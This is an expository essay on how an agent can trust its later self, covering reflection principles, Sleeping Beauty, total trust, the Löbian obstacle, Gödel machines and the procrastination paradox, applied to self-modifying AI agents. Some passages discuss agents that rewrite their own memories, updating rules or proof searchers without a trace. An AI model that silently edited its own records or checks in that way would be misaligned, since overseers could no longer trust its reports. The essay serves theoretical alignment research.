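Elga's rule corrects the present self's beliefs, but it doesn't improve the later self's decisions. The later self will act on its own probability of 10%, because nobody will be there to tell it X. A person who expects to forget what she ate for dinner tonight can safely ignore the opinion she will have about it next year, and for the same reason she shouldn't let her later self bet on it.

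An agent can also lose track of the time. In another of Elga's examples, someone without a watch waits for a train. He gives it a 50% chance of coming, and is sure that if it comes, it will arrive in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes he will begin to suspect that the hour is over, and his confidence that the train will come will fall to 40%. He can foresee the drop, but it gives him no reason to lower his confidence now. Elga's solution is for him to ask what his later self would think if that later self also knew the time.

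*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) precisely defines the two assumptions that fail in these cases. An agent's local state is all the information it can access at a given moment. A system is synchronous for the agent if the agent never has the same local state at two different times, so it always knows what time it is. The agent has perfect recall if its current local state always determines the sequence of local states it has passed through.

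The Sleeping Beauty problem violates both assumptions. Researchers toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep, and wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. On a well-known analysis, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 beforehand and 1/3 whenever she wakes. If the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads but tails means 9,900 wakings, the same reasoning makes her almost certain of tails every time she wakes. Halpern attributes the problem more to asynchrony than to forgetting, since the same structure arises for someone who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing. He argues that the intuitions behind van Fraassen's principle depend closely on both assumptions.

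### When a change of opinion counts as learning

Many philosophers now restrict the principle to cases where the agent learns something. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, for example, Spohn (2023) takes the original principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of opinion in general. But the controller's night of analysis has no list of findings, so it isn't obvious what would make the change of opinion in the morning count as learning.

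Under the test in *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024), a change from present probabilities to one of several possible later sets passes if it can be represented as conditionalising on propositions in some richer description of the world, even one the agent has no words for. Huttegger proves that this is possible exactly when the present probabilities are a weighted average of the possible later ones, with the same weights for every claim. For example, a controller that assigns a claim a probability of 0.6 and might move to 0.9 or 0.3 passes, because 0.6 is the average of the two with equal weights. If it could move only to 0.9 or 0.7, it would fail, because no weighted average of those is 0.6, and nothing it could learn would explain the change.

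Huttegger treats the test as a necessary condition for rational learning, and it can't be much more than that. The proof builds the richer description by pairing each state of the world with each possible later opinion, and it bases each pair's probability on the probability that opinion gives that state, so the later opinion tracks the truth by design. The controller whose analysis is pure noise also passes, since 0.9 and 0.3 average to 0.6. So does a later self that believes the opposite of every answer it computes. Passing shows that evidence could have produced the change, but the agent wants to know whether evidence actually produced it.

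### What a self-editing agent can promise itself

Keeping track of the time is the easiest of these conditions for a program to meet. It needs a clock outside its own memory, since restoring an old copy of the program would also set back an internal counter. Without one, a program that someone pauses, copies and restarts is in Sleeping Beauty's position.

Perfect recall is harder to achieve because, as Halpern notes, real agents often lack the memory to keep everything they learn. An agent that deliberately deletes records knows what it is deleting, so it can apply Elga's rule beforehand and keep the records that bear on future decisions. Edits that leave no trace are a more serious problem. An agent that could have rewritten its own memories is in the same position as the traveller to Shangri-La, because its later self has reason to doubt its records even if nobody altered them. The remedy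 is to record every edit in a log that the agent cannot change, which means giving up part of its power to modify itself.

The updating rule is the hardest to secure. Briggs's qualified principle requires certainty that the later self will conditionalise. An agent that can change its own updating rule could be certain of this only if it were certain it would never make a harmful change. Realistically, the best it can aim for is a small D.

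But the power to edit the rule also helps. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe an idealised reasoner, Rational Joe, who corrects any error in weighing evidence as soon as he notices it. He thinks he may still make errors, but he has no reason to expect them to lean one way, so he obeys the reflection principle on average. People rarely manage this, because they know of biases they can't get rid of. A program that discovers its degrees of belief are 0.1 too high can subtract 0.1, though it may make the correction badly, and any errors it doesn't know about will remain.

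### A later self that doubts its own opinions

A later self with a perfect memory and a sound updating rule can still break van Fraassen's principle by being modest. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if it isn't certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. If the agent plans to rely on whatever its later evidence will support, a later self that isn't sure it has weighed that evidence correctly is modest in this sense. A later self that can't tell exactly what its own probabilities are is also modest.

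Suppose the later self will assign a probability of 0.7 to the update being good if it is good and 0.4 if it is faulty, but won't know for certain which of these probabilities it has assigned. The present self can infer that the update is good if the later probability is 0.7. Its probability that the update is good, conditional on the later probability being 0.7, is therefore 1, while the principle requires 0.7.

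This happens with every modest expert. Let ρ be a set of opinions the later self might have. If ρ is modest, it assigns a probability below 1 to the later self's opinions being ρ. But conditional on their being ρ, the present self is certain that they are ρ, so its conditional opinions can't match ρ. An agent that thinks its later self has even a slight chance of being modest therefore can't satisfy van Fraassen's principle.

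Several philosophers have proposed a repair known as New Reflection:

P(A | L = ρ) = ρ(A | L = ρ).

The reasoning behind it is much like Elga's. The supposition that the later opinions are ρ contains information that the later self lacks, so the present self should adopt ρ updated on that information. In the example, both sides then give a probability of 1.

But New Reflection constrains only what the later self would think if it were told its own opinions, not the opinions it will actually use. Dorst and colleagues show this with an anti-expert. Suppose the present self gives probability 0.5 to the update being good, and the later self will give this probability 0.2 if the update is good and 0.8 if it is faulty. New Reflection holds because the later self would know whether the update is good if it knew its own probability. But if someone pays $1 for correctly naming the kind of update and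 charges $1 for a wrong answer, the later self is certain to lose $1, while the present self would expect to break even by guessing.

A different later self will give the update a probability of 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is faulty. This later self is also modest, but it always gives the truth a probability above 0.5, so it is certain to win the dollar and anyone would let it choose. The averaging form of van Fraassen's principle gets both cases wrong, because the anti-expert's probabilities average to 0.5, as the principle requires, while the useful later self's average to 0.55.

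### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues instead start from decisions, and define deferring to an expert as preferring, whatever the choice, that the expert make it using its own opinions. They then look for the rule about opinions that corresponds to this preference.

Let P(X) now also stand for the present self's estimate of a quantity X, meaning its probability-weighted average, and L(X) for the later self's estimate. Probabilities are a special case, since the probability of a claim is the estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The present self totally trusts its later self if, for every quantity X and every number t,

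P(X | L(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the present self supposes that the later self's estimate of X is at least t, its own estimate of X under that supposition is also at least t. Because X can be any quantity, including the negative of another, the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". The rule allows for modesty because it sets no upper limit on the present self's estimate when the later self's is high, and learning that the later estimate is high may well push the present one higher still.

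The theorem is that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if it expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option it could pick itself, in every decision problem with finitely many options. To see why total trust is necessary, suppose the present self's total trust in its later self fails for some X and t, so that it estimates X at less than t on the supposition that the later self's estimate is at least t. Suppose also that the later self will choose between X and a fixed sum s just below t. The later self takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and the present self expects X to be worth less than s in those cases. Otherwise the later self takes s. The present self therefore expects less than s from letting the later self choose, when it could have had s for certain.

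For the other half, suppose that in some decision, letting the expert choose does worse than some option. Dorst and colleagues consider how much more one would get by always taking a given option than by following the expert. This difference is zero whenever the expert picks that option. But a modest expert can't be sure what it will pick. They show that for at least one option, it must estimate the difference at some positive t or more in exactly the cases where it picks that option, so total trust fails for that difference.

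The rule has to cover every quantity, because trusting the expert about probabilities isn't enough, even with conditional probabilities included. Dorst had conjectured otherwise, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample by computer. There are three possible states, and the present self gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. An option pays 29 in the first state, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The expert may have any of three sets of opinions, and the present self trusts it on every probability and every conditional probability. But the option's expected payoff is positive under all three sets (6.9, 0.3 and 0.6), while the present self expects it to lose 0.26.

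It is also not enough for the later self to favor the truth. In another of their examples with three states, the later self always gives the true state a probability of 1/2. In the second state, it gives the first 6/16 and the third 2/16. If offered an option that pays 5, −1 and −10 in the three states, it accepts only in the second state, where the option loses 1. If it instead gave the first state 5/16 and the third 3/16, it would refuse the option, and an agent that considered the three states equally likely could totally trust it. A later self must also divide the remaining probability well between the false states, which is hard to check from outside.

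The result also strengthens the Dutch book argument. A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss by offering it one choice before its change of opinion and one after, each with the option of not betting, if and only if the present self doesn't totally trust its later self. Dorst and colleagues also prove that totally trusting an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided a wide range of measures counts as reasonable.

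### The forecaster who is slightly overconfident

When an expert isn't modest and the agent trusts it on every question, total trust and van Fraassen's principle coincide. But few people would trust a weather forecaster on every question, and once trust covers only some of them, the two come apart again. The LessWrong post *Local Trust*, which draws on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example. Alice forecasts rain at one of four levels, and you believe the following about her:

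| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Your own probability of rain is 40%. If you hear Alice forecast 75%, you should move to 70%, because she is a little overconfident at that level. In Briggs's terms, D is 0.05, and van Fraassen's principle fails. You can still have total trust in her about rain. At the 75% threshold, this requires that rain be at least 75% likely given a forecast of at least 75%. Such forecasts include the rare ones of 100%, and the probability of rain given one of them is (1/15 + 7/30) ÷ (1/15 + 1/3) = 75%. The requirement is also met at every other threshold.

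Suppose someone will offer you a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. You can decide now, or let Alice decide for you once she has made her forecast.

- If you decide now, at 40%, you refuse, and get $0.
- If Alice decides, she accepts at 75% and at 100%. At 75% she makes a mistake that costs you $2 on average, and at 100% she wins you $28. Her decision is worth −2 × 1/3 + 28 × 1/15 = $1.20.
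- If you could hear her forecast and then decide, you would accept only at 100%, which is worth 28 × 1/15, or about $1.87.

This bet is close to the worst case for Alice. With $25 to win and $75 to lose, her mistakes at 75% would exactly cancel her gains at 100%, so letting her decide would gain you nothing. For any other winnings and losses, letting her decide is at least as good for you as acting on your own 40%.

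An agent that postpones a decision is usually in the second position, since its later self will both form the opinion and act on it. But if the agent already knows that its later self will be overconfident at 75%, it can change the rule today so that the later self treats 75% as 70%, which an ordinary client cannot do to a forecaster. The agent then gets the $1.87.

Total trust in someone is compatible with thinking them underconfident. A comment under the post describes someone who gives rain a 50% chance and knows that Alice will say either 60% or 40%. He would be certain of rain if she said 60% and certain of a dry day if she said 40%. He thinks she is far too underconfident, but he should still prefer her probabilities to his own for any bet on rain.

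### How much trust a decision to defer requires

Total trust is the right standard for an agent that doesn't know which decisions its later self will face. The agent can restrict this standard to the questions those decisions will depend on. If all the decisions depend on whether an update is good, the agent doesn't need to trust its later self about anything else.

Deferring on a single known decision can require far less than total trust. If the controller's later self overshoots by 0.1, the true chance is 0.8 when that self assigns the update 0.9, so total trust fails. Waiting is still worth 4 − 10 × 0.1 = 3, against 2 for installing at once, because 0.8 and 0.9 are both above 0.5, the point beyond which installing is better than not installing.

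If a faulty update loses 60 instead of 10, installing has positive expected value only when the probability that the update is sound exceeds about 0.86. The present self, at 0.6, would leave the controller alone and get 0. Its later self, at 0.9, would install the update and expect to gain 3. The present self expects that installation to lose 4 and expects its later self to reach 0.9 half the time, so waiting is worth −2. The later self is as accurate as before, but its overshoot now takes it across the threshold. The agent should either correct the overshoot before deferring or keep the decision for its present self.

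## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot vouch for its later proofs

An agent that reasons in degrees of belief can tolerate a somewhat unreliable later self. For example, the controller still gained by waiting when its later self overshot by 0.1. An agent that acts only on proofs has no such margin, because it either has a proof that waiting is good enough or it doesn't.

Agents that act on proofs are worth studying because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent, the agent would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. A proof adds no comparable risk at each step if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore modelled self-modification with agents that prove things about their successors. They found that the most straightforward such agent cannot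 approve a successor that reasons as it does, and called this the Löbian obstacle.

Nobody expected a real AI to work this way. A commenter on the paper's announcement objected that a self-improving program can be modeled in countless ways, so work on any one model is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that with a formal model one can at least see exactly what it can't do. The obstacle does depend on the model, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

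### Löb's theorem and its proof

Write □A, read "box A", for the claim that the theory F proves A. The logical reflection principle is then the scheme □A → A, with one instance for each sentence A. Löb's theorem is:

If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

So F proves an instance of the principle only when it proves A anyway, and then the instance adds nothing. Löb proved the theorem to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether F proves a sentence H that it proves equivalent to □H. F does prove H, because it proves □H → H and the theorem then gives H.

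In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true would still say that if it has a proof in F, it is true. But if F proved that conditional, F would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability and one lemma about self-reference:

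- Necessitation: if F proves A, then F proves □A. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and F contains enough arithmetic to carry it out.
- Implication distribution: F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B followed by a proof of A needs only one more step to become a proof of B.
- Inner necessitation: F proves □A → □□A. This is the first rule, established inside F.
- The diagonal lemma: for any property of sentences that F can express, there is a sentence ψ such that F proves that ψ is true if and only if ψ has the property.

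The property to choose is "if F proves this sentence, then A". The lemma supplies the ψ in line 1, and the rest follows.

| Line | F proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) | Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | Implication distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | Implication distribution, from line 3 |
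| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Inner necessitation |
| 6 | □ψ → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □ψ → A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | Line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 10 | □ψ | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for every sentence A, true or false. Only line 7 assumes any trust in F's proofs, and from there A follows in four lines.

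### An agent that checks proofs

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a suggester that may be clever but that the agent doesn't fully trust. Given the agent's latest observation, the suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in F that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. If it is invalid or missing, the agent takes the fallback.

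Anyone who believes that F proves only truths can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however erratic the suggester is. The design follows the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the system beneficial, while the fallback and the proof check keep it from being destructive.

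Now suppose the suggester proposes waiting. Tomorrow the agent will make a new observation and choose again, with the same suggester, the same kind of fallback and the same theory. The suggester has to prove that waiting is at least as good as taking the fallback today. The natural proof has five steps:

1. The expected utility of waiting is the average, over tomorrow's possible observations, of the expected utility of what the later self will do after each one. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that the agent stops working as an agent before then.)
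2. If the later self took its fallback after every observation, waiting would be at least as good as the fallback today. This is an assumption about the environment. It holds for the controller, since leaving the controller alone is worth 0 on either day.
3. The agent reads its later self's source code. It proves that after each observation, the later self will either take the fallback or take an action for which F proves "this action is at least as good as the fallback".
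4. Any action of the second kind is therefore at least as good as the fallback.
5. So the later self will do at least as well as its fallback after every observation. By steps 1 and 2, waiting is at least as good as the fallback today.

To drop the words "F proves" in step 4, the agent needs the logical reflection principle for every sentence of the form "after observation o, action a is at least as good as the fallback". The other steps require only calculation and reading the code.

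By Löb's theorem, if F proved □A → A for all these sentences, it would prove the sentences themselves. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies. In the controller example, one of these sentences is that installing a faulty update, worth −10, is at least as good as leaving the controller alone, worth 0. F can refute this sentence by arithmetic, so it can't prove □A → A for it without proving its own consistency, as with 0 = 1.

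The designers approved the original agent because they believed F is sound. The agent can't approve an identical copy of itself on those grounds, even though the copy is exactly as good.

### What the agent can prove about waiting

Suppose the controller has no test, but can search overnight for proofs about the update's source code. Tomorrow's self will install the update if the search finds a proof that installing it is at least as good as leaving the controller unchanged. Suppose also that F is sound and the search will find such a proof whenever the update is good. Waiting is then worth 6, as it was with the perfect test.

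Today's self can prove that its later self will install the update only if it has a proof, but without step 4, it can't conclude that the update will then be good. It can't rule out that the later self will install only faulty updates (worth −4), because if the theory were inconsistent, the search could find a proof in favor of any update. By this argument, today's self can guarantee only −4 from waiting, so the suggester has no proof that waiting is at least as good as the fallback. The suggester does have a proof that installing at once is worth 2. If it proposes this, the agent installs at once and loses the 4 that the night's search would have added.

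Nothing is wrong with the later self in this case. Good's theorem fails to help only because the present self has to be certain that its later self will choose well, and this agent can become certain only by proof. Someone 99% sure that F is sound, who assumed the worst otherwise, would value waiting at 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−4) = 5.9, but this agent can't use the 99% in its decision.

A commenter under the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper argues against avoiding the problem with a built-in rule that information is always worth having. A sophisticated agent should look for information because it believes it will decide better with it, not because it treats the value of information as a brute fact. An agent with the built-in rule would also run the test when it had good evidence that its later self would read the result backwards. Adding the missing trust as an axiom is no better,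 since an agent that trusts its later self that much can put a task off forever.

### When the agent needs no trust

Löb's theorem rules out one way of proving that waiting is good, but the agent may find another. In the original controller example, the test has only two results, so the agent can check both today. It runs its suggester on the result "good" and sees that it will propose installing the update, with a valid proof. The agent then works out for itself that installing a good update is worth 10. For the result "faulty", it sees that its later self will leave the controller alone, which is worth 0. F therefore proves that waiting is worth 6, and the agent waits. It has checked what its later self will do in each case, so it doesn't need a general claim about its later self's proofs.

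The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe has finitely many possible observations, and its suggester always gives the same answer to the same observation. In principle, the agent could always go through the cases one by one, but the list soon becomes too long. If the later self needs a night to think about each version of the test report with 20 answers, going through all the million or so versions would take almost 2,900 years. The obstacle therefore matters most when the later self will do reasoning that the present self doesn't have time to do, which is also when thinking longer is most useful.

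### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can only find proofs up to a certain length. For any one sentence A and any one such limit, F can prove that if A has a proof within the limit, then A is true. It does this by checking every string of symbols up to that length. If one of them is a proof of A, then F proves A. Otherwise, F proves that A has no proof within the limit. But this method again means checking every case in advance, and with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters.

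The agent needs one short argument that covers every limit, and Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such arguments. Write □[n]A for the claim that F has a proof of A with at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem is:

If F proves that □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is some number m such that F proves p(k) for every k above m.

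The proof follows much the same lines as the table, but each box now has a length limit. Combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A adds a fixed number of characters. Applying a general result to a particular k adds about as many characters as it takes to write k. For inner necessitation, F has to verify a whole proof, and Critch thinks a realistic theorem prover could keep this verification to a fixed multiple of the proof's length. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, as the square root of k does. When k is above m, all these lengths fit within f(k).

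Let p(k) be the claim that the suggester's proposed update is an improvement when the suggester has k characters of working space. Suppose the agent could prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. The agent could then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold without looking at any of the proposed updates.

Critch also applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit set by k, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each copy seems unable to cooperate until the other does. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what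 would happen, and all of them either guessed wrongly or gave an invalid argument. Let p(k) be the claim that the two copies cooperate. It follows from FairBot's code that if p(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem then implies that the copies cooperate for every large enough k.

The controller would need the same kind of conditional but can't get it in the same way. FairBot makes the statement true by cooperating whenever it finds the proof, but the controller can't make an update good by finding a proof that it is good.

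### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that, before every change to itself, has to compare acting now with waiting. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, the known properties of its environment and a utility function, such as the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

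If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it will go on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The target theorem therefore compares the present rewrite with everything further search might produce. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that waiting for a different rewrite would have had lower utility. His result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. The result also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a target theorem.

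Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their own agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine and keep searching for rewrites. If a proposed rewrite is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the machine can't prove that the new one will reason consistently. It also can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. In that case its later self could accept any rewrite, and might by luck accept the best possible one.

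An agent that lacks self-trust thus favors whichever option it can take without a proof. The controller needs no proof to leave things alone, but it can't show that waiting is good enough, so it decides too early. The Gödel machine needs no proof to keep searching, and it can't show that continuing is worse than switching, so it may decide too late or never.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, under which the machine switches if the rewrite is at least as good as continuing to search. The machine still needs an upper limit on what further search could achieve, which it sometimes has. In one of his examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial method would begin with a long preparation phase that earns nothing. The machine can prove that it should start pressing at once, because no later discovery could beat the maximum.

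He also suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. This is harder than it looks, because finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they lead to are good, and the machine can't prove that in general.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is an improvement. He argues that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. But humans often rely on a program because they believe that the mathematics behind it is sound, and the machine can't rely on a program for that reason.

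### The notebook problem

The obstacle also limits how far an agent can trust its past self. *Vingean reflection* describes the notebook problem, in which an agent running out of memory starts recording its results in a notebook. It proves a difficult theorem A and writes it down. A week later it needs A again and finds the entry. It knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it can prove □A. But it can't infer A from □A, so it can't use the theorem.

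*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a version with two machines. One machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The first machine knows what it would find if it checked the proof line by line, but it still has to check every line before it can act. Sometimes it can't, because a short argument can establish that a proof exists even when the proof itself is far too long to check.

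Such an agent cannot use a result once the proof is gone. If A takes a night to prove and the agent needs it ten separate times, the agent will spend ten nights proving it, unless it can store the whole proof and has time to recheck it.

Weaver's simplest remedy changes when the agent may act but leaves its beliefs alone. Whenever a proof of A would license an action, so does a proof of □A, □□A, and so on. Suppose the agent can prove that if A is true, a certain action is safe. When it finds A in the notebook, it can prove □A. By necessitation and implication distribution, it can then prove that F proves the action safe, which is enough to act on under the new rule. The agent never concludes A, so the rule doesn't add the instance □A → A that Löb's theorem requires. If F is sound, it proves □A only if it also proves A, so the rule licenses nothing that F couldn't license in principle.

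The agent has to know how many boxes to put in front of A. Suppose the notebook lists everything the agent was entitled to act on, but doesn't record whether the agent had proved A, □A or □□A. A reader of the notebook can prove only that some number of boxes would be right, and no rule lets it act on that. The same problem arises when an agent sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy had some proof of safety, but not how many boxes the proof involved, so it has to work out the decision again.

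Benja Fallenstein's post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) gives a reason to accept this restriction. It describes a world with no beginning, where a mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, believes it. The advisor believes it because of her own advisor, and so on forever. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person is reliable, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. If everyone who passes the theorem on must attach a whole number larger than the one they received, then someone who attaches 1,585 is at most 1,585 steps from a person who proved it.

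### Why the remedy does not extend to a later self

Even when the agent knows the number of boxes, Weaver finds two kinds of case that his simple rule doesn't cover. In the first, the agent has to establish that A(n) is true for every number n, but can prove only that F proves each A(n). For example, let A(n) be the claim that the n-th string is not a proof of 0 = 1 in F. F can prove that it proves every A(n), because if A(n) is true, a finite check confirms it, and if A(n) is false, F is inconsistent and proves everything. But together these claims state that F is consistent, so F can't prove that they are all true. In the second, the agent proves "A or □A" but can't prove either part, although either would justify the same action.

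Ignoring boxes altogether would allow false conclusions. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. With the boxes removed, this becomes the false claim that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1.

Weaver's fuller remedy adds the term "assertible" to the theory. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not it has a proof in a particular formal system. The theory has a rule for inferring "A is assertible" from A, but no general rule for the reverse inference. It also doesn't include the assumption that every sentence containing the new term is either true or false. With these restrictions, the theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The agent may then act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A.

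This covers both kinds of case. For example, if every A(n) is assertible, then so is the claim that A(n) is true for every n. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false arithmetical statement, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistency is not enough for this result, because Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is itself consistent, yet its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The designers therefore still have to supply the belief that the original theory is sound.

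An agent reading a notebook entry considers one particular statement and decides for itself what to do, but to approve a later self it has to endorse in advance every judgment that self might make. Weaver suggests avoiding this by letting a second agent think but not act, so that the first agent only has to decide what to do with each reported theorem. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean protecting the part of the program that takes actions from any rewrite.

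If the later self must be free to act, the simple rule fails for the same reason as it did with the unnumbered notebook. A later self that follows the rule may act on a proof with any number of boxes. Today's self can prove that there will be some number, but not which, so the rule does not permit it to wait. It could approve a later self that accepted fewer boxes than it does or used a weaker theory, but not one that followed exactly the same rule.

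## How too much trust makes an agent postpone forever

An agent that can't trust its later proofs acts too early. One possible remedy is to give it an axiom that those proofs can be trusted. Fallenstein and Soares test this idea with an agent that can either press a button or do nothing at each step. It gets 1 if it ever presses the button, no matter when, and 0 otherwise. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program.

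The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that it will press it eventually even if it waits again. Either way it will press the button at some point, so it concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, and so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do some piece of work later.

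### The missing base case

The agent that checks a suggester's proofs can carry out this argument formally. Every step looks the same, so the agent has only one possible observation. It has two actions, pressing and waiting, and its fallback is to press. Its theory T includes the logical reflection principle for T itself. To get the agent to wait, the suggester has to prove W, the claim that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing.

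| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressing is worth 1 | The payoffs |
| 2 | Waiting is worth whatever the later self's action is worth | The later self faces the same choice |
| 3 | The later self either presses, or waits because it has a proof of W in T | Its source code |
| 4 | If T proves W, then W is true | The reflection principle |
| 5 | If the later self presses, W is true | Lines 1 and 2 |
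| 6 | If the later self waits, W is true | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | W | Lines 3, 5 and 6 |

The agent checks this proof, finds it valid and waits. The same proof is still valid at every later step.

The argument lacks a base case at line 6. If the later self waits, line 2 reduces to the claim that waiting is worth what waiting is worth, which is true of any number. Line 4 fills the gap by treating the later self's proof as a reason to believe W. A proper induction would reach a step at which the agent presses the button for a reason that doesn't depend on its later selves, and this argument has no such step. FairBot could rely on a proof about its own conduct because it responded by cooperating, which is what the proof showed it would do. But the button agent responds to its proof by waiting, which helps to make W false.

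A theory that contains line 4 for all its own statements is inconsistent, so it would prove W anyway. But the paradox also arises in consistent theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. Suppose the agent uses T₀ at the first step, T₁ at the next and so on, and waits whenever it can prove that it will press later. Each theory proves this by trusting the next one, so the agent always waits, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

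A consistent theory can do this because it doesn't have to prove which step the agent presses at. T₀ proves that the agent presses at some step. For each particular step, it can also prove that the agent doesn't press then, by a proof that traces the agent's program up to that step. Any proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many steps this way, so it never produces a contradiction.

Weaver also constructs an endless chain of agents, each permitted to activate the next. He gives each agent a number one larger than its successor's. No ordinary whole number can start such a chain, since counting down from it would eventually reach zero. But ordinary numbers work for any finite part of the chain, which is enough for consistency. Weaver suspects that every solution to the problem as it stands will be "nonstandard" in this way. His rules allow each agent to activate the next and do nothing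 else.

### Why an agent that uses ordinary set theory presses

If T is ZFC, line 4 is unavailable, so the suggester can't complete the proof. The agent then falls back on pressing and gets 1. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

An agent that reasons in ZFC makes the right choice and presses the button, but only because it can't prove anything good about its later self. This limitation isn't specific to the button, and it also made the controller install its update too early. The result also depends on what the agent does by default when it finds no proof. A Gödel machine keeps searching. It can't prove that pressing now is strictly better than searching, because it can't rule out that its later self will press, so it doesn't press.

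### A sender that counts on its own message

A similar problem came up in the design of communication protocols. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, consider a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over a line on which every message takes five rounds to arrive. If the sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, it sends the bit ten times. If it stops once it knows that the receiver has the bit, it sends the bit five times. Since one message is enough, it seems the sender should send nothing whenever it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit.

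No sender can follow this rule. If the sender is about to send the bit, it knows the bit will arrive, so the rule requires it to stay silent. If it is never going to send the bit, it knows the bit won't arrive, so the rule requires it to send. Halpern, Moses and two colleagues used the rule in a draft of an earlier work and took several months to notice the problem.

The sender doesn't procrastinate, because an agent in this framework can only know things that are true, so it can't rely on a message it will never send. An agent with an unsound theory can procrastinate because it can rely on a later button press that never happens.

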